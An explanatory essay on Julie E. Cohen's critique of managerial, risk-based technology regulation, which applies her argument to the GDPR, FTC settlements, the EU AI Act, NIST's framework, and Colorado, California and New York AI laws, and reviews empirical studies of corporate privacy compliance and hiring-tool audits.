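# Julie E. Cohen's critique of risk-based and managerial technology regulation

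## Cohen's argument about how legal duties become internal paperwork

Julie E. Cohen is a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University who writes about how digital businesses and legal institutions shape each other. For about ten years she has argued that technology regulation increasingly works by having companies write policies, assess their own risks and pay for audits. She says this approach tends to leave harmful business practices in place while making them look lawful. Most of her examples come from privacy law and from settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Her reasoning clearly applies to AI laws too, though they are not her main subject.

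Risk-based regulation scales legal duties to the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, so software for screening job applicants carries more obligations than a spam filter. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan, document and run its own system for controlling a risk, without prescribing a technology or a result. Coglianese and Lazer (2002) describe it in the subtitle of *Management-Based Regulation* as "Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals". In food safety, the standard example, a processor must work out where contamination could enter its plant, then write and follow a plan for each of those points.

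Risk-based and managerial regulation often appear together, but a legislature could also sort products by risk and then dictate exact specifications for the dangerous ones. Cohen's objection applies mainly to managerial regulation.

An impact assessment is a written review of the harms a system may cause and the planned safeguards. The firm or agency that uses the system usually conducts it. An audit checks records or conduct against a standard, and audits vary widely. US health officials periodically audit healthcare organisations against a federal data security rule. Some of the largest banks have supervisors permanently on site. A technology company under an FTC order typically hires a private firm to assess it.

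### Five steps from a duty to a file

Cohen makes her argument across several texts. The sharpest is *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, a March 2021 Knight Institute essay about privacy bills introduced in the US Congress that had ended that January. Two later papers, written with colleagues, explain the mechanics. Together, these texts describe a sequence of five steps.

A legislature or agency first states a duty in general terms, such as keeping data secure, designing for privacy or obtaining consent. Someone inside the firm then has to turn those terms into instructions. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an executive who tells staff to seek users' consent before processing "precise geolocation information", perhaps because a new state law requires it. Lawyers or engineers must then decide what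 counts as "precise" and what counts as "consent". A company that sells advertising by location has an interest in reading "precise" narrowly and "consent" loosely.

The next participant is an intermediary between the regulator and the firm, which may be a private auditor, certifier, consultant or software vendor. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* that auditors may treat the existence of internal policies as compliance without looking closely at what the organisation does. Auditors who work closely with a company may also come to see themselves as part of its compliance team. In the location example, the auditor confirms that a consent policy exists, that staff have been trained on it and that someone has signed the forms, but does not check whether users understood what they agreed to, which would cost more.

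In the fourth step, the regulator accepts the certified procedures as compliance. In the fifth, the practice continues, and the company can answer critics by pointing to the people it has hired and the audits it has bought. This result is usually called checkbox compliance, where the firm completes the required procedures without changing the conduct the law aimed to change.

The fourth step needs the most explaining, since regulators presumably know the difference between having a policy and following it. Cohen calls this process legal endogeneity, a term from the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law and brought that work together in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal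 opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until they became normal, and judges gradually began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court made a similar approach part of legal doctrine by letting employers defend against some harassment claims if they could show that they had taken reasonable care, typically through a complaint procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it.

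The process is called "endogenous" because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organisations that the law governs. Nobody has to be corrupt for this to happen, which distinguishes it from regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Cohen extends the idea from courts to agencies. Her Knight Institute essay argues that the FTC's standard-form settlements set off processes of legal endogeneity that "simultaneously internalize and dilute substantive mandates". She adds that the same processes make criminal intent harder to prove when a company breaks the law.

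Edelman's explanation for judges may not apply to agencies, though. The judges deferred because the procedures looked like fairness to them, while agency staff may accept paperwork because they cannot afford a trial. Cohen and colleagues themselves report that underfunded agencies feel pressure to settle and to avoid complex cases. A bigger budget would fix much of the problem if money is the cause, but not if officials have come to believe that a privacy programme is the same thing as privacy protection.

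### The GDPR's design duty

Cohen's clearest example of the first step is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 25 requires organisations that process personal data to provide data protection "by design and by default". Cohen objects that the regulation does not specify which design practices would satisfy this duty. She finds "a hole at the center where substantive standards ought to be", and says this is why regulators often bring cases about faulty disclosures instead.

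The other steps follow from the wording of Article 25, which calls for "appropriate technical and organisational measures", taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. The firm decides what is appropriate and records its decision. An approved certification can count towards showing compliance, so the text itself provides for the intermediary. A regulator who objects must argue that some other design was the appropriate one, with no published specification to cite.

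Still, Article 25 does give companies some specific guidance. It mentions pseudonymisation and data minimisation, and it contains one fairly concrete rule, that by default a person's data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without that person's intervention. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, adopted guidelines with worked examples in October 2020, some months before Cohen's essay appeared, though she distrusts this sort of informal rule-making. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €265 million for breaches of Article 25 and ordered specific remedies, after outsiders had used its contact-search tools to scrape users' details. So a regulator can enforce the design duty directly, although other companies learn only slowly what to build if they have to wait for fines that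 follow leaks.

Cohen would fill this gap with a design requirement, meaning a specific, publicly set criterion that a product must meet. She gives the example of her office chair, which she trusts not to collapse. If a chair does collapse, it helps more to talk about material tolerances and manufacturing specifications than about her relationship with the manufacturer. For apps, the equivalent might be a standard for what data large platforms' software kits for developers may collect and pass on.

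### FTC consent decrees and the Facebook penalty

In the United States, companies often take on the vague duty through a settlement. The FTC cannot fine a company for a first offence in most cases of unfair or deceptive conduct. Instead, it negotiates a consent decree, an order in which the company accepts continuing obligations, often including periodic outside assessments. According to Cohen and colleagues, the typical decree requires the company to set up a "comprehensive" privacy or data security programme but contains little about the product that caused the problem. If the company offends again, the FTC usually imposes a fairly small fine and a similar decree. Most major platforms now operate under such orders.

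An FTC order that became final in 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which did the assessment for the two years to February 2017, found the company's privacy controls effective. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order, by far the largest penalty it had ever imposed.

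Cohen writes that Facebook's $5 billion penalty "represented only a month's worth of earnings". That is about right for revenue but wrong for profit. Facebook reported revenue of $55.8 billion for 2018 and $70.7 billion for 2019, or between $4.7 billion and $5.9 billion a month. Its net profit was $22.1 billion in 2018 and, after the penalty, $18.5 billion in 2019. Before the penalty, profit was slightly under $2 billion a month in both years, so the penalty equaled a little over two and a half months of profit. "Earnings" in company accounts normally means profit, so in that sense Cohen understates the penalty by more than half.

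Cohen's point still holds after the correction, though it is somewhat weaker. She argues that companies treat occasional penalties as operating expenses, and a very profitable firm can absorb the loss of less than a quarter of one year's profit. But whether $5 billion was cheap depends on what Facebook gained from the conduct, which we can't determine by comparing the penalty with the company's total income.

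The terms of the 2019 order support her argument better than the sum does. Most of them concerned governance, requiring a privacy committee of the board, compliance officers, regular certifications by the chief executive, and another outside assessor. A few applied to the product itself, including a ban on using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security to target advertising.

Settlements can do more than this, and Cohen and colleagues give examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped Goldman Sachs from launching new consumer credit cards after the bank launched the Apple Card with inadequate protections. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had taken and any algorithms derived from it. In 2025 the FTC's $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over Prime subscriptions required a clear button for declining the service and an easier way to cancel.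 The Amazon case counts against Cohen's generalisation about the FTC, but it fits her diagnosis fairly well, because the statute behind it demands a simple means of stopping recurring charges, which gave the agency something definite to enforce.

### How the argument developed

Cohen began by asking, in *The Regulatory State in the Information Age* (2016), why regulators built for an industrial economy struggled with an informational one. She identified three problems they had failed to solve: the power of platforms to link markets and control access to them, volumes of information too large to manage, and threats that exist only as probabilities of future harm. The new regulatory models emerging in response were informal and financialised, and networks of experts set their standards. Cohen objected that these models were also opaque to outsiders and highly prone to capture.

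Two years later, in *Information Platforms and the Law*, she described legal institutions as arenas in which interested parties fight over what counts as "normal" business and what counts as harm. The fifth step develops this idea, since a practice that wins the label "normal" no longer needs defending. *Between Truth and Power* (Cohen, 2019) reused the title of the 2016 article for a chapter on regulation and placed it within a larger account of how law and digital capitalism developed together. *Patterns of Institutional Change* (Cohen, 2019), the introduction to that half of the book, draws on the legal scholar Marc Galanter's observation that parties who appear repeatedly in legal processes can pursue favourable rules as well as favourable results. Platforms, data brokers and financial firms are such parties. The introduction also discusses managerialism, which Cohen treats as an ideology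 tied to the effort to run government by market methods.

By 2021 Cohen had criticised box-checking, consent decrees and private auditors. In 2023 she and Waldman named the broader pattern "regulatory managerialism", meaning government by managerial techniques, informal procedure and delegation to private firms. *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement* introduced a set of articles on the subject. In it, they compare regulatory managerialism with the "new governance", a school of thought from about 25 years earlier that favoured flexible, negotiated rules and shared authority with private actors. Admirers had called that approach nimble, while critics had called it an abdication. Cohen and Waldman think both sides argued about informality and privatisation and paid too little attention to the managerial techniques and the logic behind them.

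*Reclaiming Regulatory Intermediation for the Public* (Walters, 2023), another paper in the collection, examines intermediaries in the energy sector. Walters grants that they can let an agency do more than its own staff could manage. But he thinks public values are gradually lost as a result, because private intermediaries have both the incentive and the discretion to regulate in a managerial way.

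Short (2023), in *Regulatory Managerialism as Gaslighting Government*, argues that business methods set regulatory agencies up to fail. The Regulatory Review's *Against Regulatory Gaslighting* summarises her reasons. Outsourcing saves companies money, but an agency will be blamed for a contractor's failures, so it must monitor the contractor closely, and the expense cancels the saving. Companies can choose their customers, while agencies must serve the people specified by statute. Businesses tolerate failed experiments, but the public treats a government failure as a disgrace. Politicians then cite the failures as proof that regulators are incompetent.

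If Short is right, managerial methods also help produce the weak agencies that later have to settle for paperwork. Her main example supports this less well than her reasoning does. More than 1,200 scientists and policy experts left the Environmental Protection Agency amid the hostile rhetoric of the first Trump administration, and open political attack could have driven them out whatever management methods the agency used.

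### What Cohen does not claim

Cohen and Waldman say that the legal tools of 1970s regulation were made for industrial harms and are poorly suited to informational ones, and that simply reverting to those tools "is not a realistic option".

Cohen also does not want to leave the job to individuals. Many privacy bills rely on consent, and in the Knight Institute essay she calls the continuing optimism about it "mystifying". People cannot follow what they are agreeing to, firms can manipulate the conditions in which they agree, and choosing from a menu of settings gives users no say over how the underlying system works. Companies can also infer data that someone has refused to give. In Europe, where many kinds of processing need consent, smaller firms have joined together to offer automated consent panels, which she describes as a fig leaf.

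She expects little more from private lawsuits. Courts have narrowed who may sue and which claims can proceed as class actions, and litigation focuses on injuries to particular people, when the harm may be spread thinly across millions. Public enforcement cases have some of the same weakness, because an agency that singles out a few bad actors tends to validate what everyone else is doing.

Cohen objects to documentation that replaces a public standard, but she supports audits and records that give enforcers evidence. She and her colleagues wrote in 2024 that removing audits and inspections from the regulators' toolkit "would be disastrous", and that no government could realistically carry out all of them itself. They want public control over the auditors. Their 2026 proposals include a new duty for companies to record how each policy became computer code. They concede that some firms might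 treat this duty as a box-ticking exercise too, so they would make an inaccurate or incomplete record a violation in its own right.

### Which steps can be tested

The first step in Cohen's argument is a claim about legal texts, which anyone can check by reading them. The argument does not apply to laws that set concrete public criteria for a product. It covers most of Article 25 but little of the subscription statute in the Amazon case.

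The second and third steps concern what happens inside firms and audits. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues say only that these things "can" or "may" happen, which is hard to deny, but the larger argument depends on them usually happening. The steps would fail as generalisations if researchers found that firms under broad duties regularly drop or rebuild products because of their own assessments, or that auditors whom the firms pay report failures about as often as independent inspectors who examine the same firms. Waldman's fieldwork in technology companies bears on the second step. A fair test would also have to set beforehand how much change counts, because otherwise a supporter of the theory could dismiss every new procedure as symbolic and every product change as too small.

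To test the fourth step, one could compare firms that committed similar violations, some with a full set of policies and certificates and some without. If regulators and courts treat the two groups alike, they are not accepting paperwork as compliance.

The fifth step is the hardest to establish. Cohen points out that the technology industry's reliance on surveillance has become more entrenched over two decades of FTC privacy enforcement. But this trend has no comparison case, and surveillance might have become even more entrenched without the FTC. Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms or products, only some of which were subject to the duty. If the harmful practice declined only among those subject to it, Cohen would be wrong about that law.

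The claim that compliance makes a practice *look* lawful needs separate evidence about how judges, officials, customers and employees respond to a certified firm. Whether the claim is true matters because the public loses only the cost of the paperwork if it merely fails, but if it also persuades people that the practice is acceptable, they may be worse off than with no law at all.

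## What the argument implies for the EU AI Act and US AI risk frameworks

Cohen does not appear to have published an extended analysis of the EU AI Act or US AI risk frameworks. Applying her five steps to them is an inference from her work on privacy, and she might read some provisions differently. Other scholars have made a similar complaint about the Act itself. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that many of the Act's main provisions "delegate critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves" without adequate oversight.

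The EU adopted the Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes many duties on "high-risk" uses and far fewer on most others. It also sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2026 the EU amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores applicants' CVs against the job description and gives recruiters a ranked list. The EU AI Act calls the software company the provider and the supermarket chain the deployer, and puts most of the duties on the provider.

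The provider first decides whether its tool is high-risk. The Act lists software for recruiting or selecting people as a high-risk use, but Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment later, but nobody has to approve it first. Under the Omnibus, the database entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, but it no longer has to summarise the provider's grounds. A job applicant who looks up an exempted tool therefore won't learn why the provider thinks it meets that condition.

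The provider of a CV-ranking tool has little room to argue that it is not high-risk. Article 6 makes any listed system high-risk if it profiles people, which broadly means evaluating them automatically from their personal data. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system, even where recruiters can override the scores. Software that only organises CV information into a searchable database is not high-risk. These examples come from draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems, which the Commission published in May 2026 after missing a February deadline. Because the profiling rule is fairly definite, Cohen's complaint about vague duties has less force here than it does against the GDPR's design duty.

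The argument has much more force against Article 9, on risk management. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, adopt measures against them and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but since the provider runs the process, it judges first, and an authority can disagree only afterwards.

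Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and thresholds that are "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it gives no figure, so the provider has to choose those too. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women, so that the women's rate is about 83% of the men's. The tool passes if the provider set its threshold at 80%, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators have used since 1978, and fails if it chose 90%. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes borrowing a test from safety law, under which a firm must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". That would give courts a standard to apply, although someone would still have to decide what is practicable for a hiring tool.

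Article 17, the purest example of management-based regulation in the Act, requires a quality management system made up of written policies and procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. The provider writes these documents, and no outsider has to review them before a hiring tool goes on sale. The Omnibus lets smaller firms meet parts of the duty in a simplified way, though they must keep the same level of protection.

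Harmonised standards could supply the missing numbers. European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and industry experts draft much of the text, but the presumption arises only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A standard that capped the gap in shortlisting rates between groups would come close to the design requirements Cohen wants, whereas one that only required a procedure for choosing a cap would add to providers' paperwork.

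The provider must then show through a conformity assessment that the tool complies. For hiring tools, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", with no outside body involved. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the rules. Hiring-tool providers can assess themselves even without applying a harmonised standard, but the Act requires providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, to use an outside assessor if no such standard exists or if they have not fully applied it.

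The AI Act doesn't require an auditor at this point, so the second and third of Cohen's steps merge. The Commission can later require outside assessment of hiring tools, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

The last assessment, under Article 27, requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Recital 96 explains that these are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some others such as banks and insurers. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do the assessment, but the supermarket would not, even if it screened far more people. The council does the assessment itself and notifies the authority of the results, but doesn't need its approval. The Omnibus requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much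 of the Act, to produce a questionnaire for the assessment, possibly with an automated tool. It also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This may avoid pointless duplication, but it is also likely to lead to checkbox compliance.

### Bans, fines and inspections

Other parts of the Act fit Cohen's description much less well. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban as covering recruitment, so a tool that scores a candidate's mood in a video interview is banned even if the vendor documents its risks.

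Two newer bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For systems built for that purpose, the bans are absolute or nearly so. A general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material is banned only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so the prohibition still relies on the familiar flexible standard. However, the recitals say that adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, which a regulator can test by trying to produce the images.

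Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other violations, including breaches of the duties for high-risk systems, is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

National authorities can demand documentation and training data, and can obtain source code if other ways of checking a high-risk system have proved insufficient. They can order a provider to fix a product or take it off the market, and can reclassify a system that its provider wrongly called low-risk. Under Article 82, they can also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This is probably the clearest answer in the Act's text to the worry that compliance makes a harmful practice lawful.

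The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. The AI Office would oversee a hiring tool that a large AI company built on its own model, while a national authority would still oversee a start-up's tool built on someone else's model.

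One of these new powers closely resembles the FTC settlements that Cohen criticises. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding before closing the case. But unlike the FTC in most first cases, the AI Office can impose a fine without a prior settlement. It must also publish the main content of its decisions, and it can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments.

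### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties for hiring tools do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending regulation, moved the date to December 2027. Its stated reasons are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI |
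| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
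| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The delay happened because Article 9 left the detail to standards, which made the whole timetable depend on committees that finished late. If the article had contained its own thresholds, providers could have started building to them in 2024.

A provider that lawfully sells its CV ranker before December 2027 can also keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and leave design flaws unfixed. This incentive may not matter much for software that needs frequent rebuilding, and versions intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless.

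The Omnibus also weakened the duty on staff knowledge. The original text required firms to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The new text requires them to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any specific level. Cohen's argument would predict this kind of shift from requiring a result to requiring an activity, although here legislators made the change openly and auditors played no part in it.

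### The NIST framework and Colorado's law

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Its best-known general framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary, and NIST cannot punish anyone for ignoring it.

The framework divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", the maker of the CV tool would assign responsibility and set policies. Under "map", it would describe where employers will use the tool and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing, such as comparing shortlisting rates between groups, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and whether to go ahead. NIST says that development should stop while risks are unacceptable, but it lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and decide whether to invite anyone outside to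 check the result.

Colorado tried to give the voluntary NIST framework legal weight. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that made, or substantially influenced, important decisions about people, including hiring. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the Act's duties, including using reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, running a risk-management programme and conducting impact assessments. The Act used the NIST framework as a benchmark for whether that programme was reasonable. It also gave companies a defence if they found and cured a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework or a recognised equivalent.

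This resembles the harassment defence the Supreme Court created in 1998, except that Colorado's legislature wrote it into the law from the start. Colorado also required the company to cure the violation, so written policies alone would not have been enough. Because the law referred to the "latest" version of the framework, a state law against discrimination would have relied partly on a document that a federal government hostile to such laws could rewrite. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

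EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out another weakness. Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act, so the people it was meant to protect could not sue.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. The legislature had already delayed its start from February to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. xAI argued that the law forced developers to build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement with the attorney general's agreement because the legislature was about to rewrite the law, according to LexBlog.

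Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new statute requires notices and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes a shift away from substantive obligations and the old law's focus on discrimination.

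Colorado's experience makes Cohen's argument harder to apply. She would probably have found the 2024 Act too managerial, but the legislature then moved towards disclosure rather than design requirements. She considers disclosure weak because people can do little with the information. Companies also fought the 2024 Act hard, and they would have had less reason to do so if they expected it to require only some paperwork.

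### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models, so neither would apply to the CV tool. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought its text close to SB 53's, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a set amount of computing power.

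Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it secures its models against theft. The developer chooses the thresholds. Under SB 53, the developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to hire any. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and creates an office in its financial regulator to oversee them.

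These laws hold a company to its own promises, much as the FTC does when it accuses a firm of deceiving customers about privacy, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The New York legislature first passed a firmer bill that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that prohibition but kept the published framework. Publication still has an advantage over the audit files that Cohen distrusts, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks and see when a company loosens its own.

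### Kaminski on choosing risk regulation

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, examines the choice to treat AI's harms as risks in the first place. She argues that risk regulators typically assume people will adopt a technology despite its harms, then try to fix it. With the CV tool, they would look for ways to reduce bias in the scores, and may never consider whether employers should score applicants by machine at all. She adds that risk regulation deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, can present policy choices as technical ones, and usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect.

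Article 9 of the EU AI Act, for example, limits the risks that a provider must manage to those it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the objection to a hiring tool is that applicants deserve to have a person read their applications, redesigning the tool cannot resolve it, and the article does not require the provider to consider it.

Kaminski goes further than Cohen by asking whether hiring tools belong on the market. Independent inspectors and exact public thresholds would meet most of Cohen's objections to how the Act treats these tools, but would leave that question open. Kaminski is also more sympathetic than Cohen to the reasons for risk regulation. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter paper for Lawfare, she grants that AI harms are often systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and that some have not happened yet, which makes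 lawsuits a poor remedy.

Kaminski also stresses that impact assessments are only one tool of risk regulation, alongside audits, testing, outright bans and monitoring after release. She distinguishes four models of risk regulation: a heavily quantitative one from American administrative law; one built on democratic oversight, as in US environmental reviews; a British one that directs regulators' effort towards the largest risks; and enterprise risk management, where she places the NIST standards. The AI Act combines several risk-regulation tools. Its ban on inferring emotions at work starts from the view that employers should not use the technology, so her generalisation does not hold for every part of the Act, though it does hold for the whole process that applies to the CV tool.

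In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) challenge the Act's reputation as a law founded on fundamental rights. They argue that EU technology law uses the language of rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing systemic risks and keeping institutions stable. They want to stop other countries from copying European rules on the assumption that those rules are morally superior, but they do not claim that the American approach is better. The narrow scope of the Act's fundamental rights assessment supports their argument, since a council that uses AI to screen job applicants must carry one out and a supermarket generally need not, even though the applicants have the same rights. The Act's bans and Article 82 weaken their argument, because both can stop a system on rights grounds.

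Mei and Sag also disagree with some of the Act's other critics about the GDPR. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* contrasts the Act with an earlier, "rights-based" GDPR and presents the change as a loss. Mei and Sag think the GDPR already used rights to manage risk. Cohen's reading of the GDPR's design duty is closer to Mei and Sag's view.

### The limits of reading the statutes

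The text of these laws can show who holds discretion, but not how they will use it. For the CV tool, the provider holds nearly all the discretion until the product is on sale, and public authorities then have wide powers to overrule the provider. A cautious provider could read "acceptable" strictly and abandon a tool that kept ranking women lower, while another could quickly approve the same results. An authority could test dozens of hiring tools a year or wait for complaints. The EU's high-risk duties have no compliance record yet, and Colorado's 2024 Act will never have one, so evidence of how providers and authorities behave has to come from older laws with similar duties.

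## What studies of compliance and auditing have found

The best evidence about managerial regulation comes from factories, where researchers could measure the pollution as well as read the reports. Research on technology companies is newer and consists mostly of interviews and counts of published documents. Researchers have learned a good deal from it about how firms handle their duties, but little about whether the firms' products have become better for people.

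### Privacy officers and engineers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, give the most favourable account of how companies manage privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, published in 2011, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. They then extended the work to five countries. *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* reports a total of almost 100 interviews with leading privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals.

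*Privacy on the Ground*, first published in 2015, found that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. The two countries had very different privacy rules, but both had relatively ambiguous regulation. In more rule-bound countries such as France and Spain, companies tended to set up compliance processes instead of building privacy into their everyday work.

Cohen blames vague duties for box-checking, but here it was more common under the more definite rules, roughly the opposite of what her argument predicts. One plausible reason is that a company can give a precise rule to a junior employee with a checklist, but needs someone senior to guess what a regulator with broad powers will object to next.

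Ari Waldman, who later wrote about regulatory managerialism with Cohen, studied people further down the company. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and other technologists who design products, as well as lawyers who draft privacy notices. They understood privacy narrowly, and it barely affected product design. Waldman accepts that privacy officers can set ambitious policies, but argues that they cannot on their own make a whole company follow them.

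He then studied the compliance industry for *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), interviewing privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and watching demonstrations of their products. He concluded that companies were handing their legal duties to layers of compliance specialists who saw the law from the company's point of view. *Industry Unbound* (2021) adds interviews and internal company documents. Many of the privacy staff he met sincerely believed they were protecting users, which fits Cohen's claim that legal duties can turn into paperwork without anyone being corrupt.

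Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers interviewed different people. Privacy officers with a reputation as leaders probably work for companies that take privacy more seriously than most, and they have an interest in describing their work as effective. An engineer at the same company may never hear of the strategy the privacy officer describes.

Timing explains less of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan finished their first US interviews years before the GDPR applied, but Waldman also published his first findings about three months before it did, so GDPR paperwork cannot account for his findings. Different regulators don't explain the disagreement about US companies either, because the FTC oversaw most of those companies in both projects. Regulators matter more for the comparison between countries, but five countries are too few to separate the effect of ambiguous rules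 from other differences between countries such as Germany and Spain.

Neither side followed a product through a privacy review to see whether the product ended up collecting less data. So while witnesses have described Cohen's second step, in which staff interpret a duty in the company's favour, no one has measured how often this happens.

In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman (2022) extends the argument to legislatures, relying on theory and the texts of bills instead of interviews. US policymakers had introduced more than fifty privacy proposals in about three years, and most combined individual rights with internal compliance. Waldman finds this agreement surprising in such a polarised country. He attributes it to habit, arguing that people who complete impact assessments year after year come to think privacy law consists of filling out documents, and that legislators absorb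 the same idea. But legislators would also have produced similar bills if they had copied the GDPR or California's statute, though Waldman considers this explanation incomplete.

### New York's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor must be independent, but the employer hires it. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it scores them above the median. The law sets no limit on how large the gap between groups may be.

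For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. The researchers explain that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a problem they call "null compliance". The count therefore cannot show that the employers without a posted audit, about 95% of those checked, were breaking the law.

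Some employers had lawful reasons to publish nothing. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software while only one needs an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the law does not cover an employer that ensures human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Other employers might not use these tools at all, or might send the required notice by email.

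According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. This changed how they hired, but whether it helped applicants depends on how fairly people screened them instead.

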